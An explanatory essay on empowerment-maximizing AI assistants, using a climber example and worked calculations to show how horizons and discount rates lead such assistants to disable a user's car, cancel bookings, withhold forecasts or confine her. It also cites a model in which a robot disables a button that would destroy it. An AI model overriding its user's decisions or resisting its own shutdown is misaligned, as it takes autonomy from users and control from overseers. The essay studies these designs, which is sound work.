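# Protective paternalism in AI systems that maximize human empowerment

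## What an empowerment-maximizing assistant is, and what counts as paternalism

An empowerment-maximizing assistant is an AI system that acts to increase a human's empowerment, a measure of how many different futures that person can bring about. Researchers have built small assistants of this kind for grid worlds, video games and computer programming, where the goal mostly supports the user's freedom. But a dead person cannot bring about any future, so an assistant with this goal will also tend to keep its user alive, even when the user has decided to take a risk.

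An empowerment-maximizing assistant scores each act by how many futures it leaves open to the user, now and later, and takes the act with the highest score. Suppose such an assistant controls a climber's car, front door and bookings, and tomorrow she leaves for a winter route that has killed experienced people. It could read her the avalanche forecast or order her a better beacon. It could also cancel her hut reservation or refuse to start the car. Disabling the car could score highest, but whether the assistant should be allowed to do it is a question about paternalism, which philosophers argued over long before anyone built such a system.

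### Empowerment in bits

A person's empowerment is the greatest amount of information that her possible actions can carry into the state of the world some steps later. For a state s and a horizon of n steps:

E(s) = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ ; Sₙ | s)

Here Aⁿ is the person's next n actions, and Sₙ is the state of the world n steps later. The term p(aⁿ) is a probability distribution over action sequences. I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing the person's actions reduces uncertainty about Sₙ. The formula takes the maximum of I over all such distributions. Engineers call this quantity channel capacity and use it to rate telephone lines. In empowerment, the person's actions are the signal sent, and the later state of the world is the signal received.

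Suppose the climber has a free weekend with ten yes-or-no choices, and each combination of answers reliably leads to a different state of affairs on Sunday night, so she can reach any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 outcomes. If she picks among the combinations with equal probability, the uncertainty about Sunday night is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits before anyone knows her pick and zero afterwards. The difference is 10 bits, and no other way of picking gives more, because uncertainty over 1,024 states cannot exceed 10 bits. Twice as many outcomes would add one bit. In a world without chance, the formula always reduces to a count of this sort, as Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*.

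Only outcomes that differ add to the count. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that operates four doors around a person. One door is too small for her and another leads to the same place as a third, so opening the first two adds nothing. Chance also lowers the score. If a person has two actions with different results, and each action produces the other's result one time in ten, she has about 0.53 bits of empowerment instead of 1. If that happens half the time, she has none, because her choice no longer affects the result.

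The empowerment she loses from a ban on the climb depends on how the assistant's model of the world divides up the possibilities. If the trip is one of her ten independent choices, a ban halves the outcomes from 1,024 to 512, which lowers her empowerment by one bit because the measure is logarithmic. If the trip rules out everything else that weekend, so that it is a single outcome among 1,024, the ban lowers her empowerment by about 0.0014 bits. Neither figure measures how much the climb matters to her.

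An option can raise an agent's empowerment even if the agent never uses it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes two agents in two locked rooms, one of whom has a key. The agent with the key scores higher even if it stays in its room, because the formula for empowerment takes a maximum. It may not score higher on effective empowerment, the variant the paper goes on to measure. That variant replaces the maximum with the information carried by the agent's actual pattern of behavior, and a key the agent never uses may not change that behavior.

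### From a survival rule to a goal for assistants

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed the measure for another purpose, as a goal for artificial agents and simulated evolution that nobody would have to design anew for each task. Sugar gives a bacterium more places to go, rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. In the board game Othello, players do better on average when they have more moves available. The three researchers summed up their rule as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." They also hoped the rule would help individuals survive in a world where one wrong action can kill, so the protective tendency was there from the start.

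Their agent raised its own empowerment, which they measured at its own sensors. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) considered a robot that raises a human's empowerment instead, and Du and colleagues trained assistants to do this and tested them with real users. This change raises the question of paternalism, because an assistant that holds a person back from a cliff is interfering with her, whereas an agent that keeps itself back is only being cautious.

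Such an assistant appealed to designers because it needs no model of what the person wants. The usual approach is to infer someone's goal from her behavior and then help her reach it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes why this is difficult: people make choices that are poor by their own standards, do not always know their goals, and change their minds. An assistant that acts on a slightly wrong guess about the goal can do real damage.

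Du and colleagues showed how inferring a person's goal can fail in a grid world where four heavy blocks hemmed in a simulated person and only the assistant could move them. When the assistant inferred her goal from a short list that contained it, she always reached it, in about 2.6 steps on average. She succeeded 55% of the time when the list left out her goal, and 50% when every square counted as a possible goal. In the failures, the assistant pushed a block onto the square she wanted, and she then stood beside it, giving no further clue about her goal. With an assistant that raised her empowerment instead, she always succeeded, but took 4.8 steps on average.

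*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that help programmers. The assistant writes the predictable stretch of code and stops where a language model can no longer guess well what the programmer will do next. It thus increases programmers' empowerment by leaving the less predictable choices to them. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. However, none of the programmers' choices could be fatal, so the result bears on only the easier part of the climber's case, which is leaving people to choose when their lives are not at risk.

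Helping a person without knowing her goals also has a drawback. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves that effective empowerment gives a lower bound on a person's average reward, assuming that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world and that the assistant looks far ahead. That average poorly describes a climber who cares about one summit above all else. The assistant can help her without knowing that she wants the summit, but because it doesn't know this, it gives the summit no special weight. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct cases in which an empowerment-maximizing assistant chooses to give a person broad influence over things irrelevant to any goal she might hold, when another arrangement would have let her attain all of those goals. They do not claim that empowerment is a safe objective for an AI system.

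### Scoring a state and acting on the score

E(s) is a score for a state. The distribution p(aⁿ) that achieves the maximum serves only to compute that score, and neither the person nor the assistant has to act according to it. In the simplest version, the assistant chooses its own action separately. It predicts the state that each of its available actions would lead to, computes the person's empowerment there, and takes the action with the highest score. If an action could lead to several states, the assistant averages the person's empowerment over them.

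Salge and Polani explain the difference with a cliff. An agent that maximizes its own empowerment may prefer a spot from which it could jump, because jumping is one more option. It will not jump, because its empowerment at the bottom would be low. If the ground is slippery, the agent also stays a little back from the edge to avoid falling by accident.

The assistant scores the states, but the climber decides whether to go near the edge. An open road to the mountain raises her empowerment tonight. But many designs, including the one in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, add up empowerment over future steps, counting later steps for less. That sum depends on where she will go, so the assistant has to predict her behavior. If it predicts that she will set off, the sum includes futures in which she dies on the route and every later term is zero.

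A ban also lowers the person's empowerment score, because Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compute that score given how the assistant behaves. If the assistant always disables the car before a dangerous trip, the climber can't reach the mountain, and her score falls. So the assistant has to weigh the options a ban removes against the options her death would remove.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, consider this trade-off for their own measure, which counts the goals a person could attain. They hypothesize, without formal analysis, that their robot would give someone the means to harm herself only if it believes that she most probably won't. If they are right, the climber can still use her car for dangerous trips as long as the assistant predicts that she will seldom make them.

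### Paternalism, soft and hard

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin writes that X acts paternalistically towards Y if X interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy without Y's consent, and does so only because X believes it will make Y better off or otherwise serve Y's interests, values or good.

Disabling the car interferes with the climber's liberty. For Dworkin, interference also includes lying and withholding information that a person has a right to have. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a similarly broad condition, which covers any interference with a person's decision-making. An assistant that omits a favorable forecast from the morning summary to discourage her from going therefore acts paternalistically, even if it doesn't disable the car. Reading her an accurate but frightening forecast does not interfere with her liberty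 or her decision-making.

Whether disabling the car is paternalistic can depend on the climber's consent. If she told the assistant last autumn to keep the car off whenever the avalanche danger passed a level she had set, disabling it carries out her own instruction, although if she now demands the keys, somebody has to decide which instruction counts. Motive also matters. An assistant that kept her at home to spare the rescue team would be protecting other people. A program that raises a number need not hold any belief about her welfare, but disabling the car still meets Dworkin's condition about motive because the designers chose her empowerment as the goal, expecting it to do her good. This makes disabling the car a paternalistic act by the designers.

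Soft and hard paternalism differ in when they consider interference justified, not in how gentle it is. Dworkin borrows an example from John Stuart Mill in which a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge and nobody present speaks his language. A soft paternalist would stop him by force long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he does know and wants to cross anyway, even in order to die, the soft paternalist lets him go. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes permissible to hold him all the same. In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) describes the soft position more generally as the view that interference can be justified only when the person did not choose the action in a substantially voluntary way.

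A soft paternalist would thus accept an assistant that kept the car off until the climber had heard the avalanche forecast, but would object if it still kept the car off afterwards. E(s) has no term for whether she has heard the forecast. Heitzig and Potham criticize the measure for leaving out bounded rationality, the ordinary human limits on working out what to do and then doing it. Her knowledge can affect the assistant's calculation by changing the odds of an accident, but the measure doesn't distinguish a foolish mistake from a considered risk.

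Autonomy is a person's standing to make her own decisions about her life, and writers treat it in two ways. Arneson reports an argument that it is a right, which paternalism violates even when the results are good. Dworkin describes a justification for paternalism that treats autonomy as something to protect over a lifetime, so restricting a person now can be worthwhile if it leaves her more self-governing later. His example is stopping people from taking drugs that would destroy their minds. The two views conflict in the climber's case. An empowerment-maximizing assistant fits the lifetime view closely, since it gives up some of a person's options today to give her more over the years. Du and colleagues write that their objective preserves a person's autonomy, but they tested it in a grid world and a simulated moon landing, where a crash ends the game and leaves the player unharmed.

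### Three views of the disabled car

Designers have no settled answer to the climber's case. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI systems that support human flourishing, leaves open when a system may resist a user's stated preferences for her longer-term good.

On one view, known as hard paternalism, the assistant is right to put life first. Every other choice depends on being alive, so if the risk is high enough, the car should stay off even if the climber fully understands what she is doing.

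An opposing view holds that the assistant is defective. The climber has the right to decide whether to risk her own life, and neither a machine nor its designers have the authority to take that decision from her, however many later options she would keep. The assistant may warn her and help her prepare, but it should then start the car.

On the remaining view, whether the assistant may stop her depends on how she reached her decision. If she has been drinking, has misread the forecast or is giving in to a partner's threats, the assistant may hold the car back while that lasts. Once she is sober, informed and free from pressure, it has to let her drive to the mountain.

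## How death, injury and unconsciousness score

An empowerment-maximizing assistant needs no rule against letting its user die, because death already gets the lowest possible score, 0 bits, since a dead person can take no action. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) describes death as a terminal state, which an agent stays in whatever it does. Every action in that state has the same result, which is enough to make empowerment zero, and the score stays at zero from then on.

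Salge and Polani point out that because a dead agent has no empowerment, a designer doesn't have to add a penalty for death, and that a falling score can warn a robot before it reaches a state it cannot leave. *Empowerment — An Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) goes further and treats vanishing empowerment as equivalent to an agent's death. But a person under anaesthetic also has no empowerment for the next hour, so an assistant that looks only an hour ahead cannot tell her from a dead person.

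### Why nothing scores below death

Empowerment is measured as information, which cannot be negative because, on average, learning what someone did never leaves an observer more uncertain about the result. Death therefore gets the lowest possible score, zero.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, worked out how such a floor affects an idealized agent that collects rewards and knows exactly how its world behaves. They defined death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and does nothing, and proved that the agent acts as if death were a permanent state with zero reward. If rewards are never negative and some available action has positive value, the agent avoids certain death. If the designer shifts all rewards down so that they lie between −1 and 0, the same agent seeks death. Such a shift normally doesn't change an agent's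 choices, because it lowers the value of every option equally. Here it lowers everything except death, which stays at zero and so goes from the lowest possible value to the highest.

Their theorems concern an agent's own death, but the same arithmetic applies to an assistant rewarded for its user's empowerment. Suppose a designer subtracted 12 bits at every step to make the assistant work faster, and the subtraction stopped when the user died. A user with 10 bits of empowerment would then score −2 for each step she lived and 0 afterwards, so the assistant would score higher if she died. Without the subtraction, her death could never raise the assistant's score, even though people rate some conditions as worse than death.

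*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) argues that agents that seek entropy, meaning the widest possible spread of states, avoid death in experiments only because the experimenters model it as a permanent state with zero entropy. A real dead body breaks down and mixes with its surroundings, which raises entropy, so death should attract these agents unless the model separates the agent from its environment and requires it to keep some control. Empowerment has the control requirement built in, because it is the uncertainty about the later state minus the uncertainty that remains once the person's actions are known. Decay adds equally to both, so a dead person's empowerment stays at zero.

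A designer still has to choose what counts as an outcome. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) distinguishes influence on the whole world from influence on what the agent can perceive. Early work assumed that the agent could see everything, which made the two the same. They differ for someone with a month to live whose assistant looks a year ahead. The letters she writes and the money she gives away will make a difference next year, so her empowerment over the world is well above zero. She will perceive none of it, so her empowerment over her own senses is already zero. An assistant that maximized empowerment over her senses would treat her last month as worthless, while one that maximized her empowerment over the world would have a reason to help her finish the letters. After her death both measures are zero, because she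 can no longer act.

### The risk of dying and the option to die

The calculations from here on are illustrations based on the formula, not results from published studies. The climber's free weekend has 1,024 possible outcomes, which gives her 10 bits of empowerment. Suppose she also has a 1% chance of dying before Sunday night whatever she does, say from a stroke, and that her death would erase every trace of what she had chosen. In 99 cases out of 100, the state of the world on Sunday reveals her choice in full, which is worth 10 bits. In the remaining case it reveals nothing. Her empowerment is therefore 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 bits. Any risk of death that does not depend on her actions multiplies her empowerment by her chance of survival in the same way.

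If the danger comes only from the climb, and the climb is one of her ten independent choices, the loss is smaller. Half of the 1,024 combinations now carry a 1% risk and the other half carry none, so her empowerment is about 9.96 bits. This figure is the same whether she climbs every weekend or never, because the formula doesn't depend on what she actually does. Banning the climb would reduce her empowerment by a full bit, more than twenty times the loss from the danger. An assistant that considered only the time up to Sunday would therefore not disable the car. The case for disabling it depends on later weekends, which count only if the assistant adds up empowerment over a longer period of her life.

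Death also enters the calculation as something she could choose. If she can bring about her own death, she has 1,025 reachable outcomes instead of 1,024, which adds 0.0014 bits. Choosing death would remove all 10 bits and any she would have had later. The agent on the cliff in Salge and Polani's example avoids jumping for the same reason. They assume that the agent would break in the fall or face a long climb back, and they stress that it must have a correct model of what a fall does. Without one, it would treat the bottom of the cliff as one more place to go.

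The formula also shows why the agent moves back from a slippery edge. On an open grid, an agent that can move up, down, left or right has four sure outcomes, or 2 bits, as Salge and colleagues calculate. At the edge of a cliff, one of those moves is a fall. If the agent looks one step ahead, falling still counts as a fourth outcome, so the edge also scores 2 bits. If the ground at the edge gives way one time in ten whichever way the agent moves, the edge's score drops to about 1.63 bits, and the agent scores higher one square inland.

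Looking further ahead also makes the edge less attractive, even on firm ground. In two moves, an agent in the open can reach nine squares, or 3.17 bits. From the edge, three of those nine lie beyond the drop and count as a single outcome, having fallen. That leaves seven outcomes, or 2.81 bits.

For a human user, the result depends on how likely the assistant thinks she is to use the option. Consider a gate to a cliff path that leads nowhere else. Locking it reduces her empowerment by 0.0014 bits, while leaving it open reduces it by 10 bits multiplied by the probability that she goes over the cliff. The two losses are equal when that probability is about one in 7,000. Above this threshold, the assistant locks the gate, and it applies the same threshold to a walker who might slip and to a person who has decided to jump. If the path also leads to the beach, a neighbor's house and a job, locking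 the gate removes far more than 0.0014 bits, so the threshold is higher.

### Injury on a logarithmic scale

An injury takes away some outcomes and leaves others. If an accident leaves the climber able to reach 32 of her 1,024 outcomes, she has lost 97% of them, but her empowerment has fallen only from 10 bits to 5, because each halving removes one bit. Describing disability as "near zero" empowerment is therefore wrong for most disabilities, though it fits someone who can barely affect anything.

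The share of her score that the climber loses to an injury depends on how finely the assistant divides up outcomes. If it distinguished about a million outcomes, she would start with 20 bits, and the same thirty-two-fold loss would take a quarter of her score instead of half. This choice of detail therefore affects how an injury compares with a death, which removes the whole score under any division.

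The scale also ranks lives in a way that many people would reject. A 1% risk of death lowers expected empowerment by 0.1 bits for an uninjured woman who has 10 bits, and by 0.05 bits for an injured woman who has 5. An assistant that serves both, and can remove the risk for only one, would protect the uninjured woman. If each has her own assistant, the injured woman's assistant would accept more danger in exchange for a given option.

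Heitzig and Potham give more weight to the bottom of the scale. Their objective for a robot turns each person's power, which they also measure in bits, into a penalty that shrinks as power grows. With both of their inequality settings at 1, each additional bit halves the penalty. The last column shows the penalties for the climber, counting death as 0 bits.

| Outcomes within reach | Options lost | Power in bits | Cost per step |
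|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | none | 10 | 0.001 |
| 512 | 50% | 9 | 0.002 |
| 32 | 96.9% | 5 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 0 | 1 |

The injury that took 97% of her options and half of her bits moves her score only 3% of the way from full health to death. Losing the last bit accounts for half of that range. A robot with this objective would guard a severely disabled person's one remaining choice more closely than any of a healthy person's. Heitzig and Potham chose the function's shape to protect the people with the least power, and they prove that with a strong enough setting, no gain to a few others who also have one bit can offset taking a person's last bit. The same shape puts a very wide gap between a hard life and death, so it would make the robot more protective of life relative to everything else.

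Empowerment depends on a person's surroundings as well as her body. A paralyzed woman who can move only her eyes has almost no influence in an empty room. If a computer reads her eye movements as yes or no and acts on them reliably, ten answers can select any of 1,024 outcomes, which brings her back to 10 bits. Salge and Polani observe that a robot that responds consistently to a person's actions extends that person's influence in this way. An assistant that maximizes empowerment would have good reason to build her the interface. Her score would then be as high as that of someone who could walk, and it would not account for what she can no longer feel or do with her own hands.

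### Sleep, anaesthesia and surgery

A sleeping person and a dead person are both unable to act, and they differ only in what happens later. Christov-Moore and colleagues place such conditions on a scale of irreversibility, measured by the time and energy needed to undo them. Unscrewing the lid of a glass jar is easy to reverse, breaking the jar is hard to reverse, and death is at the infinite end of the scale. Whether an assistant scores sleep and death differently depends on its horizon, which is how far ahead it looks.

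A patient under a three-hour general anaesthetic scores zero at a horizon of one hour, the same as if she were dead, because nothing she does will change the next hour. At a horizon of one month, she is unconscious for three hours in 720, about 0.4% of the time, and can still bring about nearly everything she could have without the anaesthetic by the end of the month.

Suppose the patient has an illness that kills half of untreated patients within a month, and the operation kills one patient in a hundred. Over one hour, her empowerment is 10 bits if she goes untreated and 0 if she is unconscious on the operating table, so an assistant with a one-hour horizon opposes the surgery. Over one month, her expected empowerment is about 5 bits without treatment and about 9.9 with the operation, so an assistant with a one-month horizon urges it. The two assistants maximize the same quantity and differ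 only in their horizons. The one-hour assistant would also count each night's sleep as eight hours of lost empowerment, which would give it a reason to wake her.

Salge and Polani's simulations contain a small version of this mistake. One of their robots switches off automatically when a human comes too close. Its empowerment drops to zero inside that distance, so a robot that protects its own empowerment keeps away, even though it would start working again once the human had moved on. They call the horizon, which is how many steps ahead the robot looks, a critical limitation of the approach. They write that a robot that looks a few steps ahead might stop a bullet or a fall into a pit, but it would need a far longer horizon to accept something unpleasant now for a later benefit. Surgery is one example.

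Lengthening the horizon is hard. An agent with five actions has 5ⁿ possible sequences over n steps, or about 10⁵⁰³ for a month of hourly steps. Designers therefore use shortcuts, such as testing a random sample of sequences. Salge and Polani warn that sampling works well only where each action has one certain result and the possible futures do not spread out too much. A patient's month is unlikely to meet these conditions. A designer who chose a short horizon to save computation would also unintentionally determine how the assistant treats anaesthetics.

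Heitzig and Potham show that a robot with a long-term objective can treat temporary and permanent losses differently, though their example concerns switching off the robot itself. In their model, a person has a pause button and a destroy button, and the robot's help adds to her power. For most parameter values, the robot leaves the pause button working because a pause only interrupts its help, but disables the destroy button because destruction would end that help permanently. It also disables the pause button if pauses are too likely or its help matters too much. An assistant that applied the same reasoning to its user's body would let her nap or have an operation, but it might refuse her a sedative she wanted every afternoon.

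### Coma and dementia

The length of a coma is unknown, so the assistant has to use a probability of recovery. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of waking early enough to regain nearly all of her 10 bits within the horizon. By the same rule as for the stroke, she scores about 3 bits, the same as if she had a 70% chance of dying.

If she will certainly never wake, her score stays at zero and the assistant gains nothing by keeping her alive, whatever value her family or religion places on her life. But any chance that she will wake gives the assistant a reason to continue treatment, because no outcome can score below zero and count against it. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance scores 0.01 bits. Instructions she gave before she fell ill don't affect the score, which measures only what she can do from now on.

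Coma also shows that whether a state is permanent depends on who is available to help. Christov-Moore and colleagues note that a state can be terminal from an agent's own point of view even when others could restore the agent. A woman whose heart has stopped cannot restart it, but a bystander with a defibrillator may be able to, and an assistant could be that bystander or call one. Her score is zero without help and perhaps several bits with it, so maximizing empowerment gives the assistant a strong reason for rescue in cases like this, where most people would want one.

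Dementia is harder to score because a person with dementia may still be physically able to do nearly everything she could before. Since the formula leaves out bounded rationality, she would score about as high as she did before the disease, even if she is often confused, and an assistant would have no reason to simplify anything for her.

The assistant gets the opposite result if it calculates her empowerment only from what she knows. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that doesn't know which square of an endless grid it is on. It can still move in four directions, but it can't predict where any move will take it, so its empowerment, calculated from what it knows, falls from 2 bits to zero. A woman who doesn't know which town she is in has lost much of her empowerment in this sense, though she can walk as well as ever. Neither calculation fits most people with dementia, who know some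 things about their surroundings and not others.

Heitzig and Potham's own measure lies between these extremes because it is based on a model of how people actually choose, including their mistakes. They calculate how many options a robot should offer a person who tends to choose what she wants but sometimes picks something else. At the setting they recommend, their formula gives about 19 options if she is about 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any given wrong one. If confusion reduces that ratio to 4.5, the formula gives three or four. A robot that maximized empowerment in the original sense would offer as many options as possible in both cases.

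Their robot would also sometimes ask for confirmation before carrying out an order. In one worked example, the person gives the wrong order one time in ten, and the robot asks once more before acting. A robot that maximized channel capacity would have no reason to ask. The second question could matter a great deal to someone with mild dementia who tells the assistant to transfer her savings.

If a measure of a woman's power falls when she becomes confused, it also changes how strongly the assistant protects her life. Suppose the assistant counts her power in plain bits and her score drops from 10 to 2. Each percentage point of risk of death then lowers her expected score by a fifth as much as before. But she is also more likely to leave the gas on or walk into traffic. If her risk of death is five times what it was, the two changes cancel, because a 5% risk of losing 2 bits is the same expected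 loss as a 1% risk of losing 10. If her risk rises by a larger factor than her score falls, the assistant has more reason to keep her indoors than it had when she was well.

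## How horizon and discounting decide which risks are refused

A fatal accident takes away everything a person could still have done, so whether an assistant refuses a risk depends on how many later years it counts. An assistant that counts forty more years of a climber's life will refuse trips that an assistant counting only the next twelve months would allow. Designers can limit the count with a horizon, which cuts it off at some point, or with a discount rate, which makes each year count for less than the year before.

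A horizon or discount rate can apply within each score E(s), where it determined whether surgery looked worthwhile, or to the sum of those scores over her future, where it determines how many years count. Most of the calculations below concern the sum. They are illustrations, not published results, except for figures taken from Heitzig and Potham.

### The price of an expedition

The climber wants to join a five-week expedition. At home she always has 10 bits of empowerment. The expedition gives her two more independent yes-or-no choices, so for five weeks she has 12 bits, or four times as many outcomes. Five weeks is 0.096 of a year, so she gains 2 × 0.096 ≈ 0.19 bit-years, where a bit-year is one bit of empowerment for one year.

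If she has forty years ahead of her and the assistant counts them all equally, her death would cost 40 × 10 = 400 bit-years. The break-even risk is the probability of death at which the assistant is indifferent between allowing and preventing the trip. It equals the gain divided by the loss:

0.19 / 400 ≈ 0.05%

The break-even risk for an assistant with a forty-year horizon is about one death in 2,100 expeditions. An assistant with a one-year horizon counts a death as a loss of only 10 bit-years, so its break-even risk is 0.19 / 10 ≈ 2%. If the route kills one climber in 200, the forty-year assistant cancels the climber's flight and the one-year assistant books it.

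| Years counted | Bit-years lost if she dies | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.9% |
| 5 | 50 | 0.38% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.19% |
| 20 | 200 | 0.10% |
| 40 | 400 | 0.05% |

An assistant that counts its user's empowerment to the end of her life is therefore strictest with young users. If a route kills six climbers in 10,000, the assistant keeps a user off it until she has about 32 years left to live and then allows the climb, although neither the mountain nor her skill has changed.

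A short horizon causes a different problem. If the one-year assistant moves its horizon forward as time passes, it repeats the same calculation every summer and reaches the same answer. It would let her take a 1.9% risk each year for forty years, which gives her a 54% chance of dying on one of the trips. The forty expeditions together add at most 8 bit-years, while the expected loss from dying early is about 120. The assistant never compares these totals because each decision considers nothing beyond the following summer.

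These figures assume that the expedition gives her more options than she has at home, but it may not. In a tent at 5,000 meters, she has a stove, a rope and two companions, and the weather limits what she can do. If her options there amount to 8 bits, compared with 10 at home, she loses 0.19 bit-years over the five weeks even if nothing goes wrong. There is then no break-even risk, and the assistant refuses the climb even if it is perfectly safe.

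The freedom to decide has some value of its own, but not enough to change this. Suppose that being able to choose the expedition adds one bit to her empowerment during the weekend when she decides. That amounts to 1 × 2/365 ≈ 0.005 bit-years, about 3% of what she would lose during the weeks in the tent. An assistant that adds up her empowerment would leave the choice open only if it estimated the chance of her going at less than about 3%.

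This result depends on how far ahead each score measures her influence. If E(s) measures her influence on the world a year later, five weeks in a tent hardly reduce it, since she can still act in the other 47. A longer horizon within each score therefore makes an assistant more tolerant of temporary restrictions, such as a tent or an anaesthetic, but summing the scores over more years makes it less tolerant of anything that might kill her.

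### Discounting and the death rate

Nobody knows that she has exactly forty years left. A simple alternative is to give her the same probability of dying every year, the death rate h, and to have the assistant discount later empowerment at a yearly rate d. The chance that she is still alive after t years is about e^(−ht), and the discount multiplies whatever she has then by e^(−dt). If she has E bits throughout her life, its total value is

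V = ∫₀^∞ E · e^(−(d+h)t) dt = E / (d + h)

With 10 bits of empowerment, a 1% annual death rate and no discounting, a person's future is worth 10 / 0.01 = 1,000 bit-years. A 4% annual discount rate reduces this to 10 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 200 bit-years and makes the break-even risk of any short adventure five times as high. Raising the death rate by four percentage points instead has the same effect, so an assistant will let someone who already lives with great danger take larger risks than someone who is safe.

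The two rates have different justifications. In an essay on comparing long-term effects, the philosopher Toby Ord separates pure time preference, which values a benefit less merely because it comes later, from an allowance for the chance that it never comes. In the formula, d is the time preference and h is the allowance. Ord writes that philosophers almost uniformly think pure time preference should be zero, because they regard a bias toward the present as unfair. A designer who applied that view to one person's life would leave only h, the death rate, in the formula.

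If the discount rate d is zero, an assistant can choose to keep a climber at home because this lowers her death rate from 1% to 0.2% a year, even though it also reduces her empowerment from 10 bits to 6.

| Discount rate | Freedom, 10 / (d + 0.01) | Confinement, 6 / (d + 0.002) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.5% | 667 | 857 |
| 1% | 500 | 500 |
| 3% | 250 | 188 |
| 5% | 167 | 115 |

The assistant prefers confinement whenever the discount rate is below 1% a year. Without discounting, it prefers confinement if that cuts her death rate by a larger proportion than it cuts her bits of empowerment, and here confinement cuts the death rate by 80% and the bits by 40%. This result depends largely on the logarithm, because a fall from 10 bits to 6 leaves her only 64 of her 1,024 outcomes. If the assistant added up outcomes instead of bits, it would prefer freedom at every discount rate.

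These totals also depend on a death rate that never rises with age. At a constant 1% a year, she would live another 100 years on average, and at 0.2% another 500. If the assistant stops counting after forty years and doesn't discount, freedom scores 330 bit-years and confinement 231. Confinement scores higher only if the assistant counts at least about 150 years. On these numbers, the assistant would confine people who no longer age and leave people with ordinary lifespans free.

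People in greater danger do not have this protection. Consider someone with dementia whose death rate is 20% a year. Suppose that keeping her indoors cuts it to 5% but again lowers her empowerment from 10 bits to 6. Confinement then gives her more total empowerment at any discount rate below 17.5%, and without discounting it does so after eight years. Evidence from care homes and hospitals would have to show whether confinement lowers death rates this much, but an assistant whose model contained such figures would act on them.

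Discounting also changes how an assistant compares sudden dangers with slow ones. Suppose a habit such as smoking will end a person's life after thirty years instead of forty. Without discounting, she loses 100 bit-years of empowerment, a quarter of what she would lose by dying immediately. At a discount rate of 5%, the loss is about 18 bit-years, a tenth of the discounted loss from immediate death. With a one-year horizon, the loss is zero. Salge and Polani list as an advantage of empowerment that a robot can compute it with only a short-term forward model, which predicts what its sensors will register soon after its actions. A guardian built on such a model could catch its user when she stumbles, but it would have no reason to comment on her smoking.

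Machine-learning researchers usually state the discount as a factor γ per time step, so the result depends on how long a step lasts. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses one factor for both limits. Each score measures the person's influence on a state a random number of steps ahead, 1/(1 − γ) on average, and γ also weights the later scores in the sum. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) sets γ to 0.99 in a small grid world "to promote farsighted behavior." If a step is a year, 0.99 corresponds to a discount rate of about 1% a year, the point at which freedom and confinement tie. If a step is a day, an outcome a year away counts for less than 3% of its value. For the five-week expedition, ignoring other causes of death, the break-even risk is about 0.02% with yearly steps and about 6% with daily ones.

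### Heitzig and Potham's long-term formula

A plain sum treats every bit alike. Heitzig and Potham's objective for a robot gives extra weight to low power, and their 2026 paper combines this with time and chance in one formula:

L = −log₂ mean[ ( Σₖ γᵏ · 2^(−η·Pₖ) )^ρ ]

Pₖ is the combined power of everyone concerned, k steps from now. If only one person is concerned, Pₖ is ξ times her power in bits. The term 2^(−η·Pₖ) is the penalty for step k. The formula adds up the penalties over time, raises the total to the power ρ, and averages the result over all possible futures. The logarithm turns this average back into bits, and the minus sign makes a higher L better.

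A smaller γ makes the robot focus more on the near term. A larger ξ gives more protection to the people with the least power, and a larger η favors a life of steady power over one that swings between extremes. A larger ρ gives the robot more reason to reduce uncertainty. The 2025 version corresponds to ρ = 1, and its experiment used ξ = 1 and η = 1.1.

To see what the penalties do to a single life, suppose an operation would raise the climber from 10 bits to 11 for as long as she lives, but might kill her on the table. An assistant that uses a plain sum accepts a risk p as long as (1 − p) × 11 is at least 10, so its break-even risk is 1/11, or 9.1%. With ξ, η and ρ all set to 1, the penalty per step is 1/1,024 now, 1/2,048 after a successful operation, and 1 if she is dead. The break-even condition is

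(1 − p) / 2,048 + p = 1 / 1,024

which gives p = 1/2,047, or 0.049%. The discount factor drops out because the gain and the loss both start now and last equally long. The two assistants look equally far ahead, but one accepts a risk 186 times as high as the other does.

For one person whose power stays steady, ξ, η and ρ have the same effect, and only their product matters.

| ξ × η × ρ | Break-even risk for a lifelong gain from 10 to 11 bits |
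|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.94% |
| 1 | 0.049% |
| 1.1 | 0.026% |
| 2 | 0.00007% |

As the product approaches zero, the break-even risk approaches 9.1%, its value under the plain sum. A designer who raises ξ to protect the weakest people therefore also makes the robot more cautious about each person's own life, even when nobody else is involved.

Under this formula, the expedition is almost never acceptable. With all three parameters at 1, an assistant that counts forty years without discounting would accept a risk of at most about one in 570,000 for five weeks at 12 bits. If it counts only one year, the limit is about one in 14,000, which is still stricter than a plain sum over forty years. A designer could not let the climber go by shortening the horizon alone.

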